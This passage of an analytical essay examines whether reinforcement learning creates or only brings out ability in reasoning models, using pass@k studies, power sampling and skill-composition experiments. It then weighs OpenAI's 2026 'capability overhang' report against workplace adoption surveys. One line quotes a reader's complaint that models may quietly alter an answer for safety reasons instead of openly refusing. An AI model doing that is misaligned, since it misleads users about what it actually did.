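The number of bits doesn't measure the work of finding them. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measured only the finished program, so a small set of weight adjustments counts as short even if producing it required training on 395,000 maths problems. Similarly, a six-digit combination for a safe contains only about 20 bits, yet finding it by trial and error can take a million attempts. A few hundred bytes may be enough to raise a model's score substantially, even if nobody knows which bytes.

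## Reasoning models: whether reinforcement learning creates ability or brings it out

Since 2024, developers have used much more reinforcement learning in post-training, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as maths problems and coding exercises. OpenAI was among the first to do this on a large scale, with o1. The Chinese company DeepSeek followed with R1, the first model with public weights to match o1. Both are called reasoning models, meaning that they write a long chain of thought before they answer.

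OpenAI argued that InstructGPT's extra training was too small to teach the model much. That argument is weaker for reasoning models, because their reinforcement learning can use far more compute. Researchers have therefore looked for direct evidence of whether this training creates ability or brings it out.

### Rewarding right answers

RLHF uses a reward model that predicts what people will like. For checkable tasks, a program replaces the reward model. It compares the language model's final answer with the known one, or runs the language model's code against tests, and returns a reward r of 1 for success or 0 for failure. Nobody has to write out a solution. Training adjusts the language model's weights θ to maximise the average reward, J(θ) = E[r], over the problems and the answers it writes.

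Most of the experiments below used an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model writes a group of answers to each problem, and each answer gets an advantage,

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / sd(r)

where the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards. If two of eight answers are right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right answer gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 tries will have a right answer in a group of eight less than 1% of the time.

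*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that reinforcement learning mostly brings out existing ability because pretraining determines what the model tries. Anything far from that is usually nonsense and earns no reward, so training strengthens solutions the model could already write. However, the model changes as it trains, and success on easy problems could help it solve harder ones.

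### Any success in k tries

The usual test is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. Drawing only k answers gives a noisy estimate, so testers draw a larger number, n, count the correct ones, c, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The fraction is the chance that k answers picked at random from the n are all wrong. Testers then average the result over all the problems.

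Suppose a model gets 2 right answers in 100 samples. Its pass@1 is 2%. The probability that a random 50 of those samples leaves out both right answers is 50/100 × 49/99, or 24.7%, so its pass@50 is about 75%.

Pass@k can distinguish models with the same average score. Imagine two models that each get 10% of answers right. The first always solves a tenth of the problems and never solves the rest, so its pass@50 is 10%. The second has a one-in-ten chance on every problem, so its pass@50 is over 99%. If reinforcement learning made the second model solve every problem on the first try, pass@1 would rise from 10% to 100% and pass@50 would hardly change. Researchers call this sharpening. If training created new ability, pass@k should rise even for large k.

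### Base models that catch up

Yue and colleagues compared models before and after reinforcement learning on maths, programming and problems with images. The maths models were three sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. The trained models solved more problems when given one try at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of tries grew into the tens or hundreds. On a maths benchmark called Minerva, the 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version when each had 128 tries per problem. The prompts had no worked examples, which would normally help a base model.

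In a more controlled experiment, Qwen2.5-7B was trained on 2,000 problems from Omni-MATH, a collection of competition problems, and tested on 821 others and on MATH500. The table gives percentages.

| Training steps | Omni-MATH pass@1 | Omni-MATH pass@256 | MATH500 pass@1 | MATH500 pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
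| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Training nearly tripled the Omni-MATH score for a single try, but the score for 256 tries fell by 5 points. Most of the gain came in the first 150 steps, and most of the loss later. Each step used 128 problems, so by step 450 the model had gone through its 2,000 training problems about 29 times. Some of the loss may therefore come from repeating a small set of problems rather than from reinforcement learning itself.

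Yue and colleagues also compared six training algorithms. On the Omni-MATH test, three of them raised pass@256 slightly above the base model's 69.1%, and on MATH500 all six beat the base model, by 0.2 to 1.2 points. These results are good evidence that training barely extended the range of problems the model could solve in 256 tries, but weaker evidence that training must shrink that range. Yue and colleagues left open whether a model would eventually surpass its base model with much more training. Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *ProRL* that prolonged reinforcement learning does expand the range of problems a model can solve, so the question remains in dispute.

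The lists of solved problems fit the same account. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the 7B base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In one range of problems from a programming benchmark, the trained model solved 20, and the model it started from had solved 19 of those.

Training a model on a stronger model's written solutions had a different effect. A version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored well above its base model for every number of attempts k. Imitation can therefore add ability when the examples contain something the model wouldn't have written itself. This is the reverse of the common idea that models only copy through imitation and discover through reinforcement learning.

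### Patterns from pretraining

Nobody outside Alibaba knows exactly what was in Qwen's pretraining data, so it is hard to tell what the base model had already learned. Zhao, Meterez and colleagues (2025), in *Echo Chamber*, avoided this problem by pretraining their own models of 150 million and 1 billion parameters. The data included three sets of solved maths problems, each with solutions in a recognisable format. Two sets used different styles of code, and the third used ordinary language. The researchers then trained the models with reinforcement learning on GSM8K's school maths problems and tracked which format they used.

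Within one pass through the problems, a model usually shifted to a single format, and its accuracy rose most during that shift. This wasn't always the format it had used most at the start. One small model began with 62% of its solutions in one code style and 28% in another, called TinyGSM, and ended up writing almost only TinyGSM. When the researchers doubled the amount of the first style in pretraining, the model shifted to that style instead and became less accurate. The 1-billion-parameter model shifted to ordinary language, the format it had used least at the start.

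The effect on pass@k was similar to that in Yue's experiments. In the 150-million-parameter model with all three formats, pass@64 fell slightly by the end of training.

Choosing a format explains only part of the improvement. A small model pretrained only on TinyGSM also improved. After training on GSM8K alone, a 1-billion-parameter model's score on the harder MATH-500 problems rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. The model had seen similar problems in pretraining, so much of that gain could still come from existing ability. On AIME problems from 2022 to 2024, pass@1 hardly changed but pass@64 improved, the opposite of what sharpening would produce.

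### Better sampling without training

If reinforcement learning mainly makes likely solutions more likely, sampling differently from the base model should have a similar effect. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this with power sampling, which chooses whole answers with probability proportional to p^α, where p is the probability the base model assigns to the answer and α is 4. An answer that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

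Ordinary low-temperature sampling applies the same power to one token at a time, which can give a different result. Suppose a model starts with "First" 60% of the time and "Let" 40% of the time. "First" leads to two equally likely solutions and "Let" leads to only one, so the three solutions have probabilities of 30%, 30% and 40%. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling compares 0.6⁴ with 0.4⁴ for the first word and picks "First" 84% of the time. Power sampling applies the power to whole solutions, which gives 2 × 0.3⁴ for "First" and 0.4⁴ for "Let", so it picks "Let" 61% of the time. Power sampling can therefore favour an opening that leads to one likely solution over an opening that leads to several less likely ones.

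Listing every possible answer is impossible, so Karan and Du used an approximation. The model writes a block of 192 tokens. The program then picks a random point in the text so far, has the model rewrite everything after it, and compares the probabilities of the old and new versions to decide which to keep. It does this ten times before moving to the next block. The process uses about nine times as many tokens as writing one answer, but needs no training or answer key.

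The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. HumanEval is the set of Python problems that OpenAI had tested Codex on, and GPQA is a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. The reinforcement learning used only maths problems.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
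| Reinforcement learning | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |

On MATH500, power sampling recovered 87% of the gain from reinforcement learning. Low temperature, a standard setting that requires no extra computation, recovered 67% by itself. The base model was evidently much better at these problems than its ordinary samples suggested. Karan and Du's most dramatic result was on HumanEval, where power sampling beat reinforcement learning by 59.8 points with Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini. That result is less informative because reinforcement learning had lowered the model's score from 21.3% to 13.4%.

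*Power-SMC* (2026) describes a version of the method that is 7 to 40 times faster and about as accurate, so slowness may not be a lasting obstacle.

Power sampling helped much less on harder problems. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-4B on 120 AIME problems. Reinforcement learning raised its pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. Power sampling scored 9.6% on the 2024 problems, compared with 10.0% for ordinary sampling. On the 2025 problems, it scored 13.8% to ordinary sampling's 9.6%, but always taking the most likely token did almost as well, at 13.3%. Even on MATH-500, power sampling recovered only 18% of the gain from reinforcement learning. One possible reason for the AIME results is that the solutions are long. Power sampling left more of them unfinished or stuck in repetition at the 8,192-token limit.

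### A few hundred words of help

Zhang and colleagues then ran the base and trained models side by side on the same text. They used the trained model's choice wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, and sampled from the base model everywhere else. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, but the combination scored 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain from training.

Making the base model start with "Alright", as the trained model always did in this experiment, recovered 35% of the gain. That resembles the effect of "Let's think step by step" in 2022. Other habits were harder to copy. The trained model wrote "Wait" nearly six times per answer, often before checking its work. When the researchers forced the base model to write "Wait" where the trained model tended to, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%.

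Training added more than the base model's 96% share of the text suggests. The answers averaged more than 6,000 tokens, so the remaining 4% is about 250 choices per answer, and each affects everything after it. The base model could write the steps of a solution but was worse than the trained model at choosing the next one, and no rule the researchers tried could replace the trained model in making those choices.

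The table gives pass@k on the 120 problems, from a separate run with up to 512 samples for each.

| Model | k = 1 | k = 16 | k = 64 | k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3 | 31.0 | 43.3 | 61.6 |
| Trained model | 19.8 | 39.4 | 51.9 | 61.4 |
| Base model with 4% of tokens replaced | 19.0 | 41.7 | 54.7 | 67.5 |

The base model caught up with the trained model only at 256 tries, so a study that stopped at 64 would have shown a clear expansion of ability. Combining the two models worked better than using the trained model alone at 256 tries, which suggests that the trained model's choices are useful on more problems than it solves by itself. Training had made its answers more alike, and sampling from the base model restored some of the variety. Zhang and colleagues note that this doesn't establish that training created new ways of reasoning.

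### Combining skills

The best evidence that reinforcement learning can create ability comes from artificial tasks in which researchers know what a model has learned. Yuan and colleagues (2025) first taught models separate functions, f and g, without showing them the combination f(g(x)). *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) reports that reinforcement learning then taught the models to combine the functions, and that they could use what they had learned in new settings. Although the models could already use each function alone, combining them is a separate ability.

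Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found something similar with the number game Countdown, in which a player might have to make 55 from 3, 5 and 8. One solution is (3 + 8) × 5. After reinforcement learning, models could handle more numbers than they had trained on and find solutions with unfamiliar structures. Some structures remained difficult even when they had no more steps than the easy ones. The researchers argue that pass@k hides this kind of learning because it counts correct answers regardless of how the model found them.

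Other experiments produced weaker results. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored above 69% on each of two maths skills after training but usually failed problems that needed both. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used programming tasks that simulate moving objects. Success on unfamiliar combinations rose from near zero to 60–70%, but it stayed near zero on problems that needed a qualitatively different kind of solution. The paper attributes the difference from *OMEGA* to the type of task, since merging two parts of a program is simpler than inventing a new step in an argument.

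The examples a model has seen before reinforcement learning also affect what it can learn. *Select and Improve* (2026) reports on chains of small algebra problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Models that had seen worked examples of two-part chains learned to solve chains of three to five parts. Models without those examples didn't improve, though they could do each part separately. *Select and Improve* acknowledges that this conflicts with Yuan's result. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on combined tasks, because the benefits carry over to the separate skills much better than the benefits of training on separate skills carry over to combined tasks.

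### Starting before pretraining is finished

Most studies apply reinforcement learning to finished base models, which may already be able to solve most of the test problems. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) applied it much earlier in training. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and saved copies along the way. Reinforcement learning on a copy that had seen only 4 billion tokens raised its GSM8K pass@1 from about 2% to 18%. Pass@32 also rose substantially, which the researchers call expansion, as opposed to sharpening.

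They then tried the more usual order, supervised training on worked solutions followed by reinforcement learning. Supervised training raised pass@32 a lot, and reinforcement learning then lowered it slightly. They concluded that the sharpening in earlier studies came from the supervised stage. That can't fully explain the sharpening, because Yue's maths models and Zhang's models had no supervised stage between pretraining and reinforcement learning.

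A higher pass@32 is also weak evidence of new ability, because in Zhang's experiment the trained model was well ahead at 64 tries but level at 256. From 10 billion tokens onwards, the two training orders led to about the same pass@32. Whichever comes first, reinforcement learning or supervised training, gets the credit for the improvement.

The early results were also unreliable. Between 4 and 10 billion tokens, some runs failed to improve, and the reported gains leave those runs out. Reinforcement learning compared less well with supervised training on harder problems in the style of MATH. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining increased the effect of reinforcement learning much more than quadrupling the model's size did. Copies with a higher pass@k before reinforcement learning tended to have a higher one afterwards. Bansal and colleagues had set out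 to test the idea that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, but the last two results suggest that it still depends heavily on pretraining.

### When a behaviour is within reach

In 2026 two papers tried to define the difference between bringing out and creating. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, start from training that maximises reward with a penalty for moving away from the base model. If p₀(y) is the probability the base model gives an answer y, q(y) is the probability after training and R(y) is the reward, the training maximises

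E[R(y)] − β KL(q ‖ p₀)

The KL term measures how far q has moved from p₀, and β sets the size of the penalty. InstructGPT's training used a penalty of this form. Changing the signs gives a quantity to minimise that has the same form as free energy in physics, with low energy corresponding to high reward. The best possible q is

q*(y) = p₀(y) exp(R(y)/β) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore multiplies each answer's original probability by a factor that depends on its reward. Suppose the base model gives a right answer 0.1% of the time, with a reward of 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. With β at 0.2, the formula gives right answers 13% of the time. With β at 0.1, it gives them 96% of the time. A jump from almost never to almost always can therefore come entirely from reweighting existing answers. But an answer with a probability of exactly zero stays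 at zero.

Language models give nearly every string of text at least a tiny probability, so a probability of zero isn't a useful test of what a model can't do. Li and Liu therefore use the term "accessible support" for whatever a model can practically produce with a limited budget. Training that only changes the probabilities of outputs within this range counts as elicitation, and training that extends the range counts as creation. The range includes rare answers that turn up with repeated sampling. Answers that need a long series of unlikely steps are at its edge, and reaching them may take search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. On this view, the type of training doesn't by itself determine whether ability is created or elicited. Reinforcement learning can create ability when it is combined with such aids, and so can supervised learning from a stronger model, as in Yue's experiment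 with DeepSeek-R1.

The formula gives the best possible result. An actual training run may never reach it, because the run has to find a right answer before it can reinforce one. Yue and colleagues removed the penalty from their controlled experiments, but pass@256 barely rose, so the penalty can't have been what held those models back. The definition doesn't specify a budget, and Li and Liu do not claim that accessible support has a single correct measure.

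Qu proposes measuring, before training, how often the model solves the whole problem in many tries and how well it does each step separately. If both are high, training amplifies solutions the model already has. If the model can do the steps but almost never puts them together, the case is composition-limited. If it can't do some of the steps, the case is acquisition-limited, and the model probably needs new data first.

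Qu tested the scheme on three small models, using two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. Applying F and then G to 52814 gives 28145 and then 58145. The models first learned one or both operations through supervised training, which in some cases included examples of combinations. They then underwent reinforcement learning on problems with two to four operations. Each cell shows the percentage before and after reinforcement learning.

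| Supervised training | Qwen3-1.7B pass@1 | Qwen3-1.7B pass@64 | Gemma-3-1B pass@1 | Gemma-3-1B pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 0.3 → 17.2 | 3.3 → 37.6 | 0.1 → 23.4 | 2.0 → 24.2 |
| F and G | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 47.6 | 0 → 50.0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 6.4 → 45.2 | 18.0 → 48.2 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 63.3 → 99.1 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 75.1 → 98.8 | 89.3 → 100 | 96.0 → 98.9 | 98.7 → 99.8 |

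In the third row, both models could do F and G almost perfectly but had never solved a test problem that combined them. Qwen3 learned nothing from reinforcement learning, while Gemma reached 48%. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 tries, which could be as little as one success in about 20,000 answers. That was apparently enough for training to build on. Such chance successes might also explain why Yuan's models learned to combine skills and those in *Select and Improve* didn't, though nobody has checked.

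The second row doesn't fit the scheme well. After 300 combinations, both models sometimes used G correctly within a longer problem but always failed when G was the whole problem. A test of separate steps can therefore miss a skill the model has. Qu acknowledges that no one has yet shown that measuring the steps predicts anything the success rate on whole problems doesn't.

### Whether one success in thousands is an ability

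Training could be said to have created Gemma's ability or to have brought it out. Gemma's pass@64 on the test rose from 0% to 50%, but with 20,000 tries the model before this training might have solved some of those problems too. No value of k, the number of tries allowed, is obviously right, because with enough tries even a program that picks tokens at random would eventually write a correct proof.

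Lucky guesses make results at large values of k harder to interpret. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. Yue and colleagues read the models' working to check for this. They looked at problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of its tries, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 GSM8K problems and for five of the six similarly hard AIME problems they could judge. For the trained model, the figures were 23 of 25 and four of six. This suggests that the models could solve most of these problems without lucky guesses, but the AIME sample is tiny. Programming tests are better evidence, since a program rarely passes them all by luck.

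A rare success is useful only to someone who can recognise it. A programmer with a good set of tests can run a model 1,000 times and keep the one program that passes. A person asking for medical advice can't do that, and taking the most common answer won't help if the right one appears only once in 1,000 tries. The same base model therefore has more latent capability for a task with an easy way to check answers than for one without. Reinforcement learning uses that check during training so that users don't need it afterwards.

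Consistency is a much stricter standard than pass@k. A model that is right 90% of the time on every question will almost certainly succeed at least once in ten tries, but it will get all ten right only 35% of the time. One success may be enough for someone looking for a new proof, but a model left to handle customers' refunds has to be right every time. For that purpose, making occasional success dependable is a gain in ability, even if the base model could already find each answer.

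## OpenAI's 2026 report on capability that users leave unused

By January 2026 anyone who paid $20 a month for ChatGPT Plus could use reasoning models, but the typical subscriber used them far less than the keenest ones did. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) treats this difference as a sign of a capability overhang, which the company defines as the gap between what the tools can do and how the ordinary person uses them. OpenAI sells the tools and used the report to promote OpenAI for Countries, a programme that offers governments help with education, health, cybersecurity and other services.

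### Counting reasoning tokens

OpenAI's main measure is the number of reasoning tokens, the tokens in a model's chain of thought. The company calls this "thinking capabilities". Harder questions usually make the model reason longer, so OpenAI treats the count as a sign of how deeply someone uses ChatGPT. It compared only Plus subscribers, who all had the same access to reasoning models.

The subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber. Such heavy users also used almost three times as many reasoning tokens per message, so they probably sent between two and three times as many messages. OpenAI's employees used, on average, 15 times as many reasoning tokens as the median subscriber, even without counting their use of the API or the coding tool Codex.

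The figure for employees is inflated because it compares the average employee with the median subscriber, and a few very heavy users can pull an average up. If subscribers' use follows a lognormal distribution, as quantities like income often do, a 95th percentile at seven times the median implies an average of about twice the median. The average employee would then use about seven and a half times as much as the average subscriber.

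A sevenfold difference between users doesn't mean that the typical user is missing anything, since someone who wants recipes needs less reasoning than someone debugging a program. The ratio also compares users with each other and not with what the model can do, a weakness OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote. If the company released a much better model and nobody changed their habits, the overhang would grow by OpenAI's definition, but the ratio would still be seven. If a new model solved the same problems with half the tokens, the token count would fall even though users got just as much out of the model.

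OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026), posted three days before the report's launch, defines the overhang differently, as the gap between what AI can do and the value people get from it. Token counts can't measure that gap. The investor Nathan Benaich points out in *AI adoption in 2026* (2026) that generating more tokens is evidence of activity but not enough to establish value. OpenAI's post also equates seven times the thinking with seven times the computing power, and argues that every person, business and country needs a share of computing power, which OpenAI would be one of the companies selling.

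The figures on features that people have never tried are better evidence of unused ability. Among monthly users of ChatGPT Enterprise, the version for large organisations, 19% had never used data analysis, 14% had never used reasoning and 12% had never used search, though more than four in five had tried each feature. OpenAI also cites a survey of 9,000 workers in which those who used more advanced features reported saving more time. The features may not have caused the savings, because people whose work suits ChatGPT will probably use more of its features and save more time.

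### Why Pakistan ranked above richer countries

OpenAI also compared more than 70 countries and found that the leading ones used three times as much thinking per person as the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs OpenAI for Countries, concluded in *How countries can end the capability overhang* (2026) that some countries were already solving harder problems with AI, regardless of their resources.

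"Per person" here means per Plus subscriber, not per inhabitant. OpenAI's note on methods suggests a simpler reason for the ranking, which is that the $20 subscription takes a larger share of income in a poor country, so the people who pay for it are likely to be unusually keen. Suppose that 5% of people in one country subscribe and use 10 units each, while 0.1% subscribe in another and use 30 units each. The second country uses three times as much per subscriber, but the first uses about 17 times as much per inhabitant.

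Other comparisons included everyone with a ChatGPT account. The widest gap was in coding, where users in Singapore sent more than three times as many messages as users in a typical country. For more accessible uses, such as looking up information, users in leading countries sent only 46% more. Singapore may simply have more programmers, and OpenAI lists the mix of industries as a possible cause.

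### Undiscovered, unused and unreleased ability

The capability overhang that Jack Clark described in 2022 consisted of abilities that nobody had found, whereas OpenAI's 2026 report is about abilities that the company advertises and explains in an appendix. A developer can also keep a trained model private, and then the public can't use its abilities, however well people use the products on sale.

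| Ability | Why people don't benefit from it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Undiscovered | Nobody has found how to bring it out | Text-davinci-002's skill at word problems before researchers asked for steps |
| Unused | It is on sale, but people don't use it | Data analysis, for 19% of active Enterprise users |
| Unreleased | The developer hasn't made the model available | GPT-4 in the autumn of 2022 |

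The gap between released and unreleased models had become a public issue by late 2026. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Madison Mills (2026) reported for Axios that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than those they had released. More than two dozen sources described internal debates about these models. Many employees doubted that the companies could release them safely, and some thought future models should be kept for internal use or that training of new ones should stop. OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

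The sources were anonymous, but there is public evidence of what such models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. The gap between released and unreleased models is sometimes smaller. In August, Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) described a model that Anthropic used heavily for coding and generating data but had no plans to release. Anthropic reported a noticeable improvement on many internal tasks, though smaller than the one between two earlier models that year.

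Neither teaching the public to use AI better nor improving the interface would give people access to unreleased abilities. The developers' own staff use these abilities, so they are not idle.

Whether an ability is undiscovered or just unused depends on whose knowledge counts. In *The Overhang*, Ethan Mollick (2026), a business professor who writes about AI, describes asking OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra for a trailer for his new book. The model built an animated scene in Blender, a complex 3D modelling program. Mollick hadn't known that it could operate Blender, though OpenAI may well have.

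### Whether existing models are enough

Mollick argues that the models of September 2026 were already good enough to transform large parts of the economy, and that people were barely using the models' abilities. He had one model turn Zork, a text-only game from 1977, into a 3D game. Another reconstructed the writer Umberto Eco's library from videos, photographs and catalogues, placed about 5,000 books on its shelves and marked which placements were guesses. He estimates that projects like these would have taken people weeks.

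The results are impressive, but Mollick chose the projects and could tolerate flaws in them. He also stresses that he knew enough about Zork, Eco and his own book to see where the AI went wrong. He thinks people who bring deep knowledge and good taste to AI get much more out of it. If so, some of the performance comes from the user, and a person without that knowledge couldn't get the same results just by using the model more.

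In *Frontier Overhangs*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) also thinks models have improved faster than people can use them. He was responding to a call by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, to slow the development of the most advanced models. Thompson believes the concern for safety is sincere, but points out that a slower pace would also benefit the leading companies commercially by giving them time to reduce these overhangs.

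Some of that work would be on software rather than on users. Thompson had argued earlier in 2026 that Claude Opus 4.5 became dramatically more useful because Anthropic changed Claude Code, the scaffold around the model, and not because of the model itself. He has since become less sure that AI companies need to build the scaffold themselves, partly because he built one of his own. His account of Opus 4.5 is an observation and doesn't include a test of the same model in the old and new software.

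Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* that the speed at which people and organisations change will limit AI's effects more than the technology's capabilities will. In their example from medicine, AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years, so the next question is how to make testing faster. They agree with Mollick that AI is transformative, but their explanation puts less of the responsibility on individual users, who can't redesign their company's approval process even if they learn every feature of ChatGPT.

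Kapoor and colleagues also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked results and on open-ended ones. In their first test of open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the papers that leading agents wrote. Benchmarks with clear answers can therefore make the overhang look larger than it is, because some of the capability people seem to leave unused may not yet exist for the work they do.

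### Use at work and company results

Most American workers had tried AI by 2026, but far fewer used it regularly. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in August 53% used it at work at least a few times a year, 32% at least a few times a week and 16% daily. Daily use was 44% in technology but 8% to 17% in most other industries. About half of employees said their organisation had integrated AI, but only 26% said it had communicated a clear plan for doing so.

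In organisations that had introduced AI, 65% of employees said in May that it had improved their productivity, but only 14% strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done. The 14% leaves out people who saw a moderate change. Still, another Gallup article, Andy Kemp's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026), reports a similar pattern. Frequent users said they spent less time searching and writing, while most reported no change in collaboration or mental effort.

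Company results were weaker still. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey in which 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive. Only 37% attributed any of their organisation's operating profit to AI, about the same as a year earlier. About 6% attributed at least 5% of operating profit to AI and also called its impact significant. Their organisations tended to redesign work around AI instead of adding it to existing routines, as Kapoor and colleagues would expect.

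McKinsey's survey covered 1,719 people in 97 countries, and Benaich notes that more than a third worked for organisations with over $1 billion in revenue. Nearly nine in ten said their organisation regularly used AI for something. By contrast, a representative US Census survey for a period ending in early May found that 19.8% of businesses had used AI in the two weeks it asked about. McKinsey's figures are therefore a poor guide to the average business, but they suggest that even large companies with plenty of access had trouble turning use into profit.

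### Unreliable tools or neglected ones

OpenAI's account implies that people would benefit from using AI more, but they may be avoiding it because it makes too many mistakes. OpenAI cites its own test, GDPval, in which leading models completed about 70% of professional tasks as well as an expert would. That score is high, but a worker could still have little reason to use a tool that does worse than an expert on the other 30%.

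Suppose a task takes an hour by hand. Asking the AI takes 5 minutes, checking the result takes 20, and 30% of the time the worker has to do the task by hand anyway. The average is 25 + 0.3 × 60 = 43 minutes, a saving of 17. If checking takes 40 minutes, the average rises to 63, which is slower than working by hand. If checking still takes 40 minutes but the AI succeeds 95% of the time, the average falls to 48. Low use can therefore be sensible for work that is slow to check, even when the model usually gets it right.

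A lawyer told Fortune (2026) that AI made things up in legal research, even with tools built for lawyers. In the Gallup survey Fortune was reporting on, 46% of people who had AI available at work but didn't use it said they preferred their current way of working. Roughly four in ten cited ethical objections, data privacy or doubts that AI could help. The preference for current ways of working may reflect neglect or a disappointing first attempt with AI.

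In *Closing the capability gap between frontier AI and everyday use in 2026*, Fidji Simo wrote for OpenAI that "raw intelligence won't be enough" and that reliability was a basic requirement. One reader replied that the models were unusable in a commercial product because they might quietly change an answer for safety reasons instead of refusing.

Unreliability can't be the whole explanation, though. Gallup found that employees whose managers actively support AI are 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, and there is no obvious reason why their tools would make fewer mistakes. The difference probably reflects encouragement and permission at least partly, although managers may also be more supportive where AI works well. Organisations also seem slow to adapt. OpenAI says the length of tasks that AI can complete has doubled about every seven months, which would more than triple it in a year,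 yet the share of McKinsey's respondents reporting any effect on profit didn't change. Longer tasks don't guarantee dependable work, but if the models' limits were the main obstacle, such rapid improvement should have had some visible effect.

About one in five of McKinsey's respondents also said that operating costs, including the price of tokens, had limited their use of AI.

The strongest evidence for neglect comes from comparing people who use AI for many purposes with those who use it for few. In *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points*, Kemp (2026) reports that 45% of people who used AI for one or two purposes said it made them more productive, compared with 90% of those who used it for seven or more. Kemp warns that this doesn't prove that adding uses would help, because people who find AI valuable look for more uses and some jobs offer more of them. A trial could settle the question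 by teaching randomly chosen employees to use more features, then measuring the work they do rather than the tokens they use, but OpenAI's report doesn't describe one.

### The parallel with 2022

These figures support an important claim in the product reading of ChatGPT, that low use is weak evidence of low ability. In 2026 people were not using features they had already paid for, much as most of the public had ignored the GPT-3.5 models before ChatGPT. A change in the product can therefore cause a sudden rise in use, and Thompson's account of Claude Code describes a recent case in which new software mattered more than a new model.

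Making a model easy to reach doesn't get people to use everything it can do. More than 800 million people a week were using ChatGPT by the time of OpenAI's report, and the company still saw a large and growing overhang. Getting people to use more of a model's ability was easier with the chat page in 2022, because someone who asked for a poem could judge the result at a glance and didn't need an employer to change anything.

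## Forecasting gains that need no new base model

Forecasters usually have some warning of a new base model, because training one takes months and a great deal of money, but they have much less when an existing model gets better. In March 2024 METR, a research group formerly called ARC Evals, tried to measure how large such improvements had been for GPT-4.

### Agents built on the same GPT-4

METR tested agents, which are language models with a scaffold that lets them act repeatedly, for example by running a command, reading the result and choosing the next one. The 195 tasks included repairing servers, building a small web service, answering hard science questions using the web and making rough numerical estimates. METR allowed 500,000 tokens per task, and by that point the agents' success rates had stopped rising.

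| Agent | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 base model, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 of June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

OpenAI's post-training raised the success rate by 26 percentage points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold. OpenAI had finished training the GPT-4 base model in about August 2022. Anyone who judged GPT-4's prospects as an agent from that base model would have missed the gain from post-training, which came within ten months.

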